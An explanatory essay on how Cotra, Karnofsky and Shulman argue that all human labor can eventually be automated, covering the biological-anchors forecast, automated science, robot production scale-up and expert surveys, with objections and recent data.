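# How AI safety and forecasting writers argue that all human labor can eventually be automated

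## What full automation means, and Ajeya Cotra's framing of 2020

Full automation of labor means that machines can do every job better and more cheaply than human workers. Several writers on AI risk and forecasting argue that this can eventually be achieved, and Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky and Carl Shulman have done much to shape the argument. Cotra circulated a long draft forecast of advanced AI in 2020. Karnofsky drew on it in "The Most Important Century", a blog series that includes his 2021 argument that automating science is enough to transform the world. Shulman described in 2023 how robots would take over physical work, and in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* he described companies that AIs run without any people. All three had ties to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk. Karnofsky co-founded it, Cotra was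 a senior research analyst there, and Shulman advised it.

People who doubt that all human labor can be automated often have a particular job in mind. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee debated when AI systems could sustain themselves without human help. Lee put the chance of "never" at 10 or 20 percent. He thinks people are still needed, among other jobs, to climb telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cable and to move through crawl spaces to connect it.

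Someone who goes further than Lee and says a machine will never do the cable technician's job may mean that no machine could do it at any price. Or they may accept that a machine could do it but doubt that it would ever be cheaper than a technician. Lee leans toward this second view. He imagines a prototype robot that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days. Someone could also grant that the robot is both able and cheap, but still expect people to keep the job because customers prefer them or the law requires them.

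Saying that machines could do a job is different from saying that they could do it more cheaply than people, or that they will in fact replace the people who do it. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that robots in the US can already perform about three-quarters of physical job tasks but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, the cost-competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10%, and Anthropic counts preferences and regulation as further barriers. The robots also mostly manage the three-quarters in limited settings. General repair work, the category closest to the technician's, is largely out of their reach even in highly controlled environments.

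### A definition by impact

In her report, Cotra asked when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial or Agricultural Revolution did, rather than when all jobs would be automated. She and Karnofsky call AI with an effect of that size transformative AI, a term Karnofsky had used in this sense in 2016. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that it was unclear what would count as change "comparable" to the Industrial Revolution. Cotra defined the change by growth rate, telling the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that the world economy doubles about every 25 years and that transformative AI would make it double every two and a half.

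Output that doubles every 25 years grows about 2.8% a year, since 2^(1/25) is roughly 1.028. Output that doubles every 2.5 years grows about 32% a year, since 2^(1/2.5) is roughly 1.32, which is just above the 30% a year at which forecasters call growth explosive. Over 25 years, output doubles once at the old rate but ten times at the new rate, ending up 1,024 times as large.

By this definition, the transformation has happened if output doubles in two and a half years, whatever the machine is like inside. Cotra told Filan that people would ask "But what if it doesn't have feelings?" or "what if it can't love?", and she wanted a definition that left such questions open. She admitted that this made the definition less concrete, since it gives no picture of the system itself.

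Cotra expected that a system could be superhuman at some things, have gaps elsewhere, and be somewhat less capable than a person overall, and still meet the definition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone likewise stress that AI could have very large effects without human-level cognitive abilities, and they cite nuclear weapons as a narrow technology that permanently changed warfare. Transformative AI therefore does not require full automation. An economy growing at 32% a year could still employ cable technicians, and proof that their jobs would never be automated would not have refuted Cotra's forecast. The forecast could also come true without showing that every job will be automated.

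### The argument from the brain

Cotra needed a concrete proxy to put a date on something so loosely defined. She imagined a "virtual human", a program that could do the range of things a human worker can do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She argued that if developers could train such a program and run many copies of it, growth would speed up by the required factor. She thought a virtual human would be sufficient for transformation and probably a little more than necessary.

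Cotra treats the human brain as a "proof of concept" for a virtual human, according to a guide to her report published in 2022 by the research group Epoch AI. A brain is a physical system, and brains already do the thinking in every job that people hold, so some physical system can do that thinking. The remaining questions are whether a computer can be such a system and how large it would have to be.

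Cotra based the size on a study by her colleague Joe Carlsmith of how much computation the brain performs. Its central estimate starts from the brain's roughly 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to each other. Each synapse fires about once a second, and each firing does work equivalent to between one and ten floating-point operations, or single steps of computer arithmetic. At the low end, that comes to about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The nerve cells themselves may be doing something more complicated, but there are about a thousand synapses for every nerve cell, so each cell would have to do more than a thousand times a synapse's work to dominate the total.

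Many people find this too simple and suspect that the brain does more computation somewhere. Carlsmith reviewed the possible sources of extra computation and judged most of them implausible. If he was wrong, the required machine is bigger and comes later, but the brain is still a physical object that does the job.

Cotra then set the machine's size at ten times the brain's. She reasoned that human designs tend to be worse than evolved ones. Eyes have higher resolution than cameras, take up less space and take less energy to make. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves, but they are far more expensive to manufacture. She guessed from such comparisons that a machine built with the methods of 2020 would need to be a couple of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) larger than an evolved one. She then removed one factor of ten because a transformative model need not do everything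 a brain does, which left a factor of ten based on judgment rather than measurement.

A computer as powerful as the brain still needs the right program. Cotra thought this was the flaw in forecasts that Ray Kurzweil and others had made since the 1990s, which put human-level AI at roughly the time when such a computer became cheap. Developers find the program by training a model, which means having it attempt a task a huge number of times and adjusting its internal settings after each attempt. The computation required depends heavily on how long the model must act before its performance can be judged. A next-word prediction can be checked at once, while a game of StarCraft may take ten minutes to produce a winner, and in natural selection it takes years to see whether an animal reproduces. Cotra did not know which of these a transformative model would resemble, so she divided her probability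 among six "biological anchors". The figures below are from Epoch AI's guide.

| Anchor | Basis for the training cost | Central estimate (operations) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like model, feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
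| Neural network, long horizon | The same, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Genome | Model with as many adjustable settings as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra reserved the last 10% of her probability for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. Her full range for the computation needed for training covered about 22 orders of magnitude. After adding assumptions about cheaper computing, better algorithms and bigger budgets, she arrived at a median date of 2050. These estimates are now of historical interest. When she released the draft, she warned that they were very much in flux and asked readers not to share the graphs on social media.

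### What the brain does and does not prove

The argument strongly supports the claim that machines could do the thinking in any job, but it gives little support to the claim that they could do it cheaply. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that training a model ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take days or months would cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world, even though the brain already showed that the feat was possible. Cotra included low cost in her description of the virtual human, who works "about as cheaply" as a person, and did not derive it from the brain. Her comparison of eyes and cameras counts slightly against low cost, since a human-made copy of an evolved organ can work well and still cost more.

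The argument also doesn't imply any dates. Those come from price trends and the weights in the table, and a reader can accept the proof of concept while rejecting both the trends and the weights.

A remote worker also cannot do physical work. By Anthropic's count, the physical tasks that robots can already do in some setting fill 34% of US working hours, and that excludes the physical tasks robots cannot yet do. A virtual human could direct a technician over a headset but could not climb the pole. Human bodies are physical systems too, which suggests that machines could eventually match them, but Lee has doubts about this step. He told Cotra that engineers build airplanes that outdo birds in some respects but are nowhere close to building a machine that can land on a branch with a bird's energy efficiency. A hand that heals after a cut may depend on materials that manufacturers do not know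 how to make. These doubts are more about cost and time than about possibility, and Lee himself thinks that enough smart AI would probably figure something out.

### An objection in principle

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded the German AI company Cognotekt, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, deny that the brain proves human-level AI is possible. *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022) argues that such AI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They say that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that lets them operate inside a computer. Smith told the University at Buffalo that overcoming these barriers would take a mathematical revolution greater than the invention of calculus. The revised second edition (Landgrebe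 and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument and has chapters on why machines will master neither human language nor social interaction.

This objection targets the weakest step in the existence argument, from "a physical system does it" to "a computer could do it". The weather is also a physical system, but no computer can predict where it will rain on a given afternoon next year.

The best reply is that an employer needs the work done, not a model of anyone's brain. Developers train a language model on examples until its output is good enough, without writing equations for the nervous system, much as aircraft designers got people into the air without reproducing a bird. Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion follows only if matching human performance requires modeling the human system that produces it, and the existence argument does not need that premise. A defender of the book can answer that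 a trained network is itself a mathematical model, fitted to past behavior, and that workers keep meeting situations unlike those in the past. That is a serious objection, but it replaces a proof of impossibility with the question of how well a trained network handles new situations, which experiments can settle.

Karnofsky had already replied in 2021 to a milder version of the complaint, that AI merely recognizes patterns and does not truly understand. He conceded that it might turn out to be correct. But he wrote that people's own reasoning often breaks down in unfamiliar contexts, and that the critics had not described "true reasoning" precisely enough to predict what would be hard for AI systems. The record since then mostly favors him. Systems trained on broad data now converse, write essays and write code, which is hard to reconcile with a chapter on why machines will not master language,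 unless "master" means something stricter than doing the work. The critics still have some evidence on their side. In January 2026 Cotra wrote that AI agents surpassed human experts on one-shot tasks but lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory, the abilities a worker uses when a situation is new. Nobody has shown that this lag is permanent.

### Cotra on an economy without people

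Cotra now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and has replaced her 2020 target with a more demanding one. In the same January post, she defined a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that sustain them, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. She thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she put the probability of it existing by the end of 2026 at 2.5%.

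The new target, a self-sufficient AI population, requires physical work. Robots would have to mine quartz, etch chips and keep the power grid running. The definition of transformative AI allows gaps in what AI can do, but a gap anywhere in that chain would make self-sufficiency impossible. The target still differs from full automation, because with no people left, nobody would need a nurse or a primary school teacher, and a self-sufficient AI population could be very bad at both jobs.

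*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra 2026) divides the path to automation into stages by asking what would happen to a sector if its human workers vanished. At "adequacy", machines alone could barely keep some output going. Cotra noted that in every major sector so far, output would fall to zero without people; tractors, for example, can't run a farm by themselves. At "parity", losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, because they would no longer be worth their food and the overhead of dealing with them. Chess has already reached supremacy if the goal is the most wins per dollar. Adequacy is close to the claim that machines could do the work, and supremacy to the claim that they could do it more cheaply. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that supremacy in making AI systems would extend to practically any goal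 whose achievement an alien observer could check, such as mining ore or launching something into space. That condition excludes work whose value to the customer depends on a person having done it.

Cotra has recently underestimated how fast AI would improve. In January she guessed that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. Cotra (2026) reported in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that a new model had already reached about 12 hours on this measure, with a very wide margin of error, and that her forecasts felt much too conservative.

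By November she was discussing a METR investigation which found that AI capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was holding. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used that doubling to estimate how much the researchers had sped up. Capability is the product of training compute and better algorithms, so if algorithms alone account for the doubling, they must be improving two to three times as fast. Algorithmic progress needs both experiments and labor. If the two matter about equally, labor's contribution must grow by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and accounting for this brought her estimate to roughly ten times, with much uncertainty. She wrote that naively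 extrapolating the trend implies superintelligence within a year.

That calculation covers research done at a computer, while Lee's doubts concern physical work, such as jobs on a pole or in a crawl space. His median date for self-sufficient AI is 50 years away, and he gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20. He expects specialized machines to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs and firms to hire people for the rest. That remaining work is scattered, so if a resource comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, so progress in AI would carry over to machines that factories already produce. She guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to keep current AI systems running, and she wants someone to map the whole production chain and track how fast that number falls.

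## Karnofsky's 2021 argument that automating science is enough

Cotra's virtual human could do any job that a person can do remotely. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, argued that AI with a narrower range of skills could transform the world, provided those skills covered research. He described a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA: one AI system, or a collection of them, that can do essentially all the human work involved in speeding up science and technology. (He apologized for the acronym in a footnote.)

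PASTA could lead indirectly to the automation of every job. It might be unable to teach a class or look after a patient, but if it did research much faster than people do, it could invent machines to do those jobs. It would amount to a far larger research force than today's engineers, and someone who says that no robot will ever replace the cable technician is probably thinking of what those engineers could build. Karnofsky thought PASTA might quickly lead to "digital people", human minds that run on computers, which could presumably do any desk job.

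Karnofsky avoided the more common term "artificial general intelligence" because he thought the debate over it carried unnecessary baggage, and because something narrower was enough for his argument. But PASTA may not be much narrower in practice. A system that can read a literature, design equipment and work out why an experiment failed could probably do a lot of other work too. The definition is also vague about speed. A system that made science move slightly faster would technically satisfy it, but his argument depends on science moving many times faster.

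### How developers might build it

Karnofsky started from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. He argued that an AI could in principle learn research the same way, by playing a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement". Its moves would include downloading papers, taking notes and designing experiments, and a panel of human judges would rate how fast the AI was advancing science.

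He called this wildly impractical, and expected developers to divide up the work instead. They could train separate AIs to write papers, critique blueprints or design manufacturing processes, using data from people who already do these things. "Manager" AIs would then allocate the work. Other AIs would learn to judge papers, one for originality and another for errors, and their judgments could be used to train a third AI to write original, correct papers. To train the originality judge, he suggested that one AI could assess papers using their later citations, and that its verdicts could train a second AI to assess new papers from their contents and the earlier literature.

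Developers might also teach an AI general skills first, such as brainstorming or learning from a textbook. That would take a huge amount of trial and error, but the AI could then learn science from textbooks about as efficiently as a student does. Karnofsky pictured this happening through many AI systems, each profitable in its own way, rather than through a single project. Their combined abilities would grow until they could do everything in research that used to require a person.

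The AI judges have turned out to be harder to build than the sketch suggests. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 6,749 scientists rate research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. AI judges, including the best models, agreed only weakly with the scientists, and telling a model to act as a scientist barely helped. But a fairly small model trained on the scientists' ratings beat the leading models by up to 27% and matched human peer reviewers in consistency. AI judges therefore look feasible, at least if people supply the ratings. However, the scientists favored ideas resembling their own and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. An AI that learned from a judge trained on their ratings would likely pick up the same preferences.

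### From more ideas to more researchers

People have ideas, and some of those ideas make it possible to support more people, who have more ideas. Karnofsky thought PASTA could run this loop much faster, because its ideas would include better and cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems. For example, if AI systems designed chips, better chips would make it possible to run more designers. Today's computers help with research, but they can't do everything needed to have new ideas and copy themselves more efficiently, so innovation still depends on people, whose numbers grow slowly.

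PASTA systems could copy themselves, sometimes only temporarily, and run at different speeds. They might also edit their own minds to become better researchers. Karnofsky did not rely on this last possibility, since he thought it could be enough for the systems to match humans at making more PASTA systems.

Automating researchers makes the loop possible, but whether it speeds up depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Suppose that 1,000 AI researchers take a year to halve the cost of running an AI researcher, so the same budget pays for 2,000. If the next halving takes the same amount of work, they finish it in six months, and the 4,000 after them need only three. The process would run into some physical limit within two years. If each halving takes twice as much work as the one before, the number of researchers doubles once a year. If each takes three times as much, the second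 halving needs 18 months and the third needs 27, so the loop slows down.

### The last 1%

After readers responded to the series, Karnofsky wrote in *Weak point in “most important century”* that the weakest point of the series was its reliance on full automation. AI might be able to do only 99% of what scientific progress requires. For example, it might propose experiments but not run them, run them but fail to get regulatory clearance, or match people intellectually but be held back because people don't instinctively trust it. The remaining 1% could become a bottleneck and greatly reduce the effect on growth.

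Karnofsky added that even if AI did 100% of the human work, AI systems might still have to wait for the results of real-world experiments. Automation can't remove this wait, because nobody is working during it.

Karnofsky considered the objection "about right as stated". He admitted that he had not spelled out how each step in research could become fast or automatic, or shown that AI could avoid the bottlenecks. He based his confidence partly on many conversations in which he had judged how well informed the different parties were, and acknowledged that this was less reliable than a detailed list of what AI can automate.

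His main reply was that extreme automation need not reach the whole economy. It might be enough for AI systems to develop increasingly efficient computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that could build more computers in space, where energy and metal are abundant. The panels would power robots that supply materials and build computers, which would run the AIs that improve all of these technologies. Energy, materials and computing power could then grow explosively even if people kept every job in schools and hospitals.

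Under this reply, the argument no longer depends on automating many of the hardest jobs, including those where customers want a human being. But the list still covers a lot of work. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems running, which suggests how much work the word "computers" covers, and Lee's mine in Chile would be part of it. The reply also makes the argument depend less on automating research and more on automating physical production, about which Karnofsky offered little detail.

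### What AI researchers expected

Karnofsky also worried about the expert forecasts that the series cited. The experts had estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Taken literally, that would be enough for his argument, but he suspected that the experts might be imagining something slightly weaker.

A later survey gives him good reason for suspicion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports forecasts collected in the fall of 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. They told both groups to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human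 is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. The dates below come from averaging the individual forecasts.

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The 50% dates for automating all tasks and all occupations are 69 years apart, and the gaps in the 2016 and 2022 surveys were more than 60 years. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much, since occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents may have considered physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. Despite the instructions, they may also have answered the occupation question by predicting when employers will replace people, rather than when machines could do the work more cheaply.

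The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. People can think of obstacles more easily when they have a particular surgeon in mind than when they consider "every task".

Smaller changes in wording also moved the dates. When Grace and colleagues asked how many years it would take for the every-task milestone to have a 50% chance of being reached, the answer was 17 years. When they named future years and asked for the probability by each, the answers implied 34 years. The survey is therefore weak evidence about timing, but even with the more pessimistic wording, these researchers, taken together, gave at least even odds that full automation would eventually become feasible.

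Some of the detailed forecasts have already proved wrong. Respondents expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a new home after 17 years, to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals after 22, and to solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems after 27. AI had done both of the mathematical tasks by November 2026, but it had not replaced electricians. When respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable, the most common category was computer and mathematical work.

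Experts still disagreed in 2025 about AI's prospects in mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of those in one survey gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30%. Grace led another round of the researcher survey in 2024, but the results were not yet out when Grace (2025) described the methods in *FAQ* in October 2025.

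### Proofs, experiments and waiting

Mathematics is close to the best case for Karnofsky's argument. A computer can check a formal proof against fixed rules, so an AI can write a proof, find out whether it works and try again, entirely on a computer. Biology and chemistry also rely on lab experiments. To check a predicted protein function, for example, someone has to build the protein in a lab and test it in a living system. Hall (2026) reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI has solved open problems in mathematics but has not accelerated drug discovery nearly as much.

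Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, a survey of 637 US and UK scientists, found that AI saved these scientists nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection.

Checking AI's output also uses up some of the time it saves. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of that time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Gamble (2026) points out in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that in physical fields, checking the output means running the experiment. Codreanu told Gamble that people would still have to validate results in the short and medium term, even if the models became very good.

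These findings fit the worry about the last 1%, but a growing backlog doesn't mean science has slowed down. A lab that tests as many hypotheses as before but has twice as many to choose from will report a longer backlog, and may choose better ones. The researchers also recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have overrepresented frequent AI users, and they did not assess the quality of the waiting hypotheses. Scientists who use AI are mostly optimistic. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) surveyed academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

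The survey also can't show what would happen if AI ran the laboratories, as PASTA would have to. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that existing automated labs are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, that work with animals is much harder to automate, and that the labs can be prohibitively expensive. Cost can therefore be an obstacle even for experiments that machines can already do.

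Shulman addressed the wait for slow experiments in his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He argued that AI researchers could do a great deal of work in parallel and replace some physical trials with simulations. He had not yet found a convincing case that any proposed bottleneck would block progress entirely.

Parallel work helps most when experiments don't depend on one another. A thousand labs can test a thousand drug candidates at once, but they can't learn in a month whether a drug is safe after five years of use. Simulation could shorten some of these waits, but Hall notes that the data for training models of complex experiments is hard to get. Shulman makes a stronger case that AI could speed up science a lot than that it would speed up every field equally. Slow experiments are also a bigger problem for Karnofsky's claim about this century than for the claim that all labor can eventually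 be automated, because waiting decades for some results could delay full automation without preventing it.

AI research may be the first science to go through the loop, because its experiments run on computers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predict that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest among them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

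The biggest reason for the change was the METR investigation that Cotra also used. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even under Kokotajlo's model, the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 was below 4%. Their simpler extrapolations put the new milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They published quickly and warned of possible modeling errors, but doubted these would change the main conclusions. The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though they urgently want one.

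A Superhuman AI Researcher would automate one field, whereas PASTA must cover all the research that matters for technological progress. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That AI would cover most of the thinking PASTA requires, but biology and materials science would still need people or robots to run experiments.

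## Shulman's 2023 account of how robots would take over physical work

Karnofsky's argument left physical production mostly unexplained. Many people can imagine software becoming very capable, but not how it would lay cable or pour concrete without hands. Shulman addressed this objection in June 2023, in a long interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He answered that AI would first direct people to build robots, which would then build more robots.

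Shulman expected software to improve first because it spreads fastest. An improved program can run at once on every chip its owner already has, whereas a new chip design takes months to reach production and doesn't improve existing ones. He therefore assumed that AI would automate AI research before it changed much in the physical world, producing the equivalent of hundreds of millions of researchers. The rest of his account depends on that assumption. These automated researchers would then learn to control equipment that computers can already operate, such as cars and industrial robots, by running many machines in parallel and practicing in simulation.

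Factories were making only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, and Shulman thought hands were probably the scarcest part. Companies make few robot hands partly because they lack the software to control them, and this low production is part of the reason the hands are expensive.

### People as hands

In Shulman's account, people would do the physical work under AI direction until there were enough robots. Billions of smartphones already have cameras, microphones and a way for an AI to talk to their owners. Shulman imagined an untrained worker wearing a headset while an AI that understood every part of the process told them what to do.

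Shulman argued that even factory workers spend only a limited part of the day moving things, and the rest looking at them or deciding what to change. If hand movements are about 10% of all work, a rich country could get roughly ten times as much manual labor by giving the thinking to AI and moving people into physical jobs. He thought that coaching everyone toward the level of the best workers might multiply output a further five or ten times, since average income worldwide was around $10,000 a year while skilled workers in rich countries could earn more than $100,000. He called this view naive because it ignores the time needed to build tools for all these workers.

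The tenfold gain in manual labor looks like an upper limit. An AI can instantly tell a bricklayer which brick comes next, but the bricklayer still has to walk to the pallet and wait for the mortar to set. Many office workers also live far from any construction site or could not do heavy work for long. But this stage needs no new robots, so AI's lack of hands is a weak objection to it.

### From cars to robots

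Shulman then proposed converting car factories to make robots. The car industry made over 60 million vehicles a year and took in more than $2 trillion, while the industrial robot industry took in tens of billions. He cited the precedent of the Second World War, when American companies converted civilian factories to military production over several years without superhuman AI managers.

Shulman estimated that the existing car industry could make a billion human-sized robots a year if it built a similar mass of robots instead of cars. He didn't give weights, but the estimate works if a car weighs 1.5 tonnes and a robot 90 kilograms. Sixty million cars would then weigh 90 million tonnes, the same as a billion robots. An industry ten times as large would make 10 billion robots a year and still be only about a third of the 2023 economy. The robots would then outnumber people and work around the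 clock, and human manual labor would no longer matter much to production.

However, mass is a poor guide to how hard something is to make. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière (2026), looks at the supply of parts instead. A humanoid robot typically contains 20 to 40 reducers, the gear units that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 17 million reducers a year of the three precise types that robots use, and a billion humanoids would need at least 20 billion. Even if all reducers of the scarcest types went into humanoids, current output would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

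Denain and Rivière also checked the wartime precedent. US fighter production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before mobilization and 2.8 a year during it. The synthetic rubber industry took four years to grow from almost nothing, even with massive government funding. Converting a car plant can be quicker. Ford switched one in Louisville from gasoline to electric cars in eight to ten months.

They then supposed that robots became able to do most manual work and that demand surged at the end of 2027. The first four rows below give their figures, and the last two give Shulman's.

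| Humanoids per year | Basis |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | Production in 2025 |
| 500,000 | Most that current reducer output allows |
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable by the end of 2030 |
| 5–10 million | Plausible by the end of 2030 if reducer makers expand aggressively |
| 1 billion | Car industry converted at its existing size |
| 10 billion | Robot industry ten times the size of the car industry |

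Denain and Rivière assumed that ordinary human engineers and managers would run the expansion, and they mostly set aside robots that build robots. Shulman's account relies on both superhuman management and robots building robots. Their study makes his figure of a billion robots a year look remote, but it is best read as an estimate of how the expansion would begin. Going from 10 million robots a year to a billion takes between six and seven doublings, which is nearly seven years at one doubling a year and less than two years at one every three months.

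### How long a doubling takes

The doubling time is how long a stock of computers, robots and factories takes to produce another of equal size. Shulman began with a simpler quantity, the time a machine takes to earn back its price. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and does work for which a skilled professional would charge $100 an hour. It pays for itself after 300 hours, or less than two weeks.

Shulman compared a robot with a factory worker who earns $50,000 a year. A robot working all 168 hours of the week would work about four times as long as someone on a 40-hour week, so at the same wage it would do about $200,000 of work a year. If it cost $50,000, it would pay for itself in three months. Shulman himself gave rougher figures of "a few hundred thousand dollars" of value a year and a payback time of "some months".

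Shulman warned that financial and physical returns would diverge. The $200,000 reflects what people charge for their labor, which would fall once robots were plentiful. To double, the whole system has to produce enough robots, factories and materials to copy itself, whatever they sell for.

Doubling quickly also raises costs. Suppose a factory costs $1 billion and makes 100,000 robots a year. If that cost is spread over ten years of production, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each robot. If the economy is to double within a year, the whole cost falls on one year's output and adds $10,000 to each. Shulman therefore assumed that capital costs would rise about tenfold. He expected mass production, better designs and the end of payments for human skill to offset this increase by cutting costs by a factor of ten or more. He concluded that the doubling time would fall below a year and then to months.

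The conclusion depends heavily on both of these tenfold figures. As a rough check, suppose the entire cost of a robot rose tenfold to $500,000, with no savings. A robot doing $200,000 of work a year would take two and a half years to cover the cost of another. If savings cut the cost to a third, that would fall to ten months, and if they cut it to a tenth, to three months. Shulman gave reasons to expect large savings but did not show how large they would be. Even a doubling time of two and a half years would match the growth rate that Cotra used to define transformative AI.

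*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a slower estimate than Shulman's. It argues from standard data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Binder works at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so this estimate comes from the same circle as Shulman's and isn't an outsider's check.

Forethought, a research group, uses the term "industrial explosion" for the whole process. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide it into AI-directed human labor, machines that copy themselves, and atomically precise manufacturing, which would build products atom by atom. They also discuss the case for doubling times of a week. Shulman noted the controversy over whether atomically precise manufacturing would work and did not rely on it. He thought ordinary robotics led to many of the same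 conclusions.

Some people find such rates of construction absurd, but Shulman replied in his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours that the workforce grows along with the task. Just as 10,000 people can build a power plant big enough for 10,000 people, he said, a larger population of robots could build more plants. He acknowledged that legal limits on building are costly in cities such as New York, but pointed to the speed of construction in China and Dubai. Such limits could keep robots out of many places for a long time, though they don't make robots less capable or more expensive to run.

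### What living things show

Shulman also used living things to show that physical systems can copy themselves quickly. Some bacteria divide every 20 to 60 minutes when food is abundant, and fruit flies can have hundreds of offspring in a few weeks. Cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, can double in a day under ideal conditions, so solar power alone can support copying within days. His argument extends Cotra's from the brain to the rest of the body.

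The fact that some organisms double within days doesn't show that robots could copy themselves that fast. A bacterium absorbs molecules from the water around it, while a robot needs steel, magnets and chips that many separate factories make from mined materials. Shulman said that ideal conditions for cyanobacteria are hard to maintain. He added that brains grow with random connections, so nobody could copy an existing AI into one as they can with a chip. The organisms that double within days can't do factory work, and humans, who can, take well over a decade to grow up.

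Bodies are better evidence for the more modest claim that machines can do physical work at all. In the 2024 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman answered the view that robots can't exist by arguing that technology at least as good as biology must be possible, because living things already work that well. A human body runs on about 100 watts. He estimated that capturing 5 or 10% of the sunlight that reaches Earth would provide a million watts per person, enough for 10,000 human-sized robots each if they were as efficient as bodies. This argument about physical limits leaves doubters such as Lee without an account of how or when engineers would build such a robot.

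### Robots in 2026

The stock of industrial robots is growing much more slowly than in Shulman's scenario. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, from the International Federation of Robotics (2026), reports that the stock grew 9% in 2025 and that factories installed more than 600,000 new robots. At that rate, the stock would double in about eight years. The federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029. The industry is also still small. In January, the federation's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) put the market value of installations at a record $16.7 billion, less than 1% of the car industry revenue that Shulman cited.

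Shipments of humanoids are growing much faster, although estimates vary. For 2025, they range from just over 13,000, according to the research firm Omdia (reported in Fortune, 2026), to more than 18,000, according to the market research firm IDC (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly 300% more than a year earlier. Tao and Zhang (2026) cite a Chinese industry report claiming over 40,000 shipments from China alone in the same six months.

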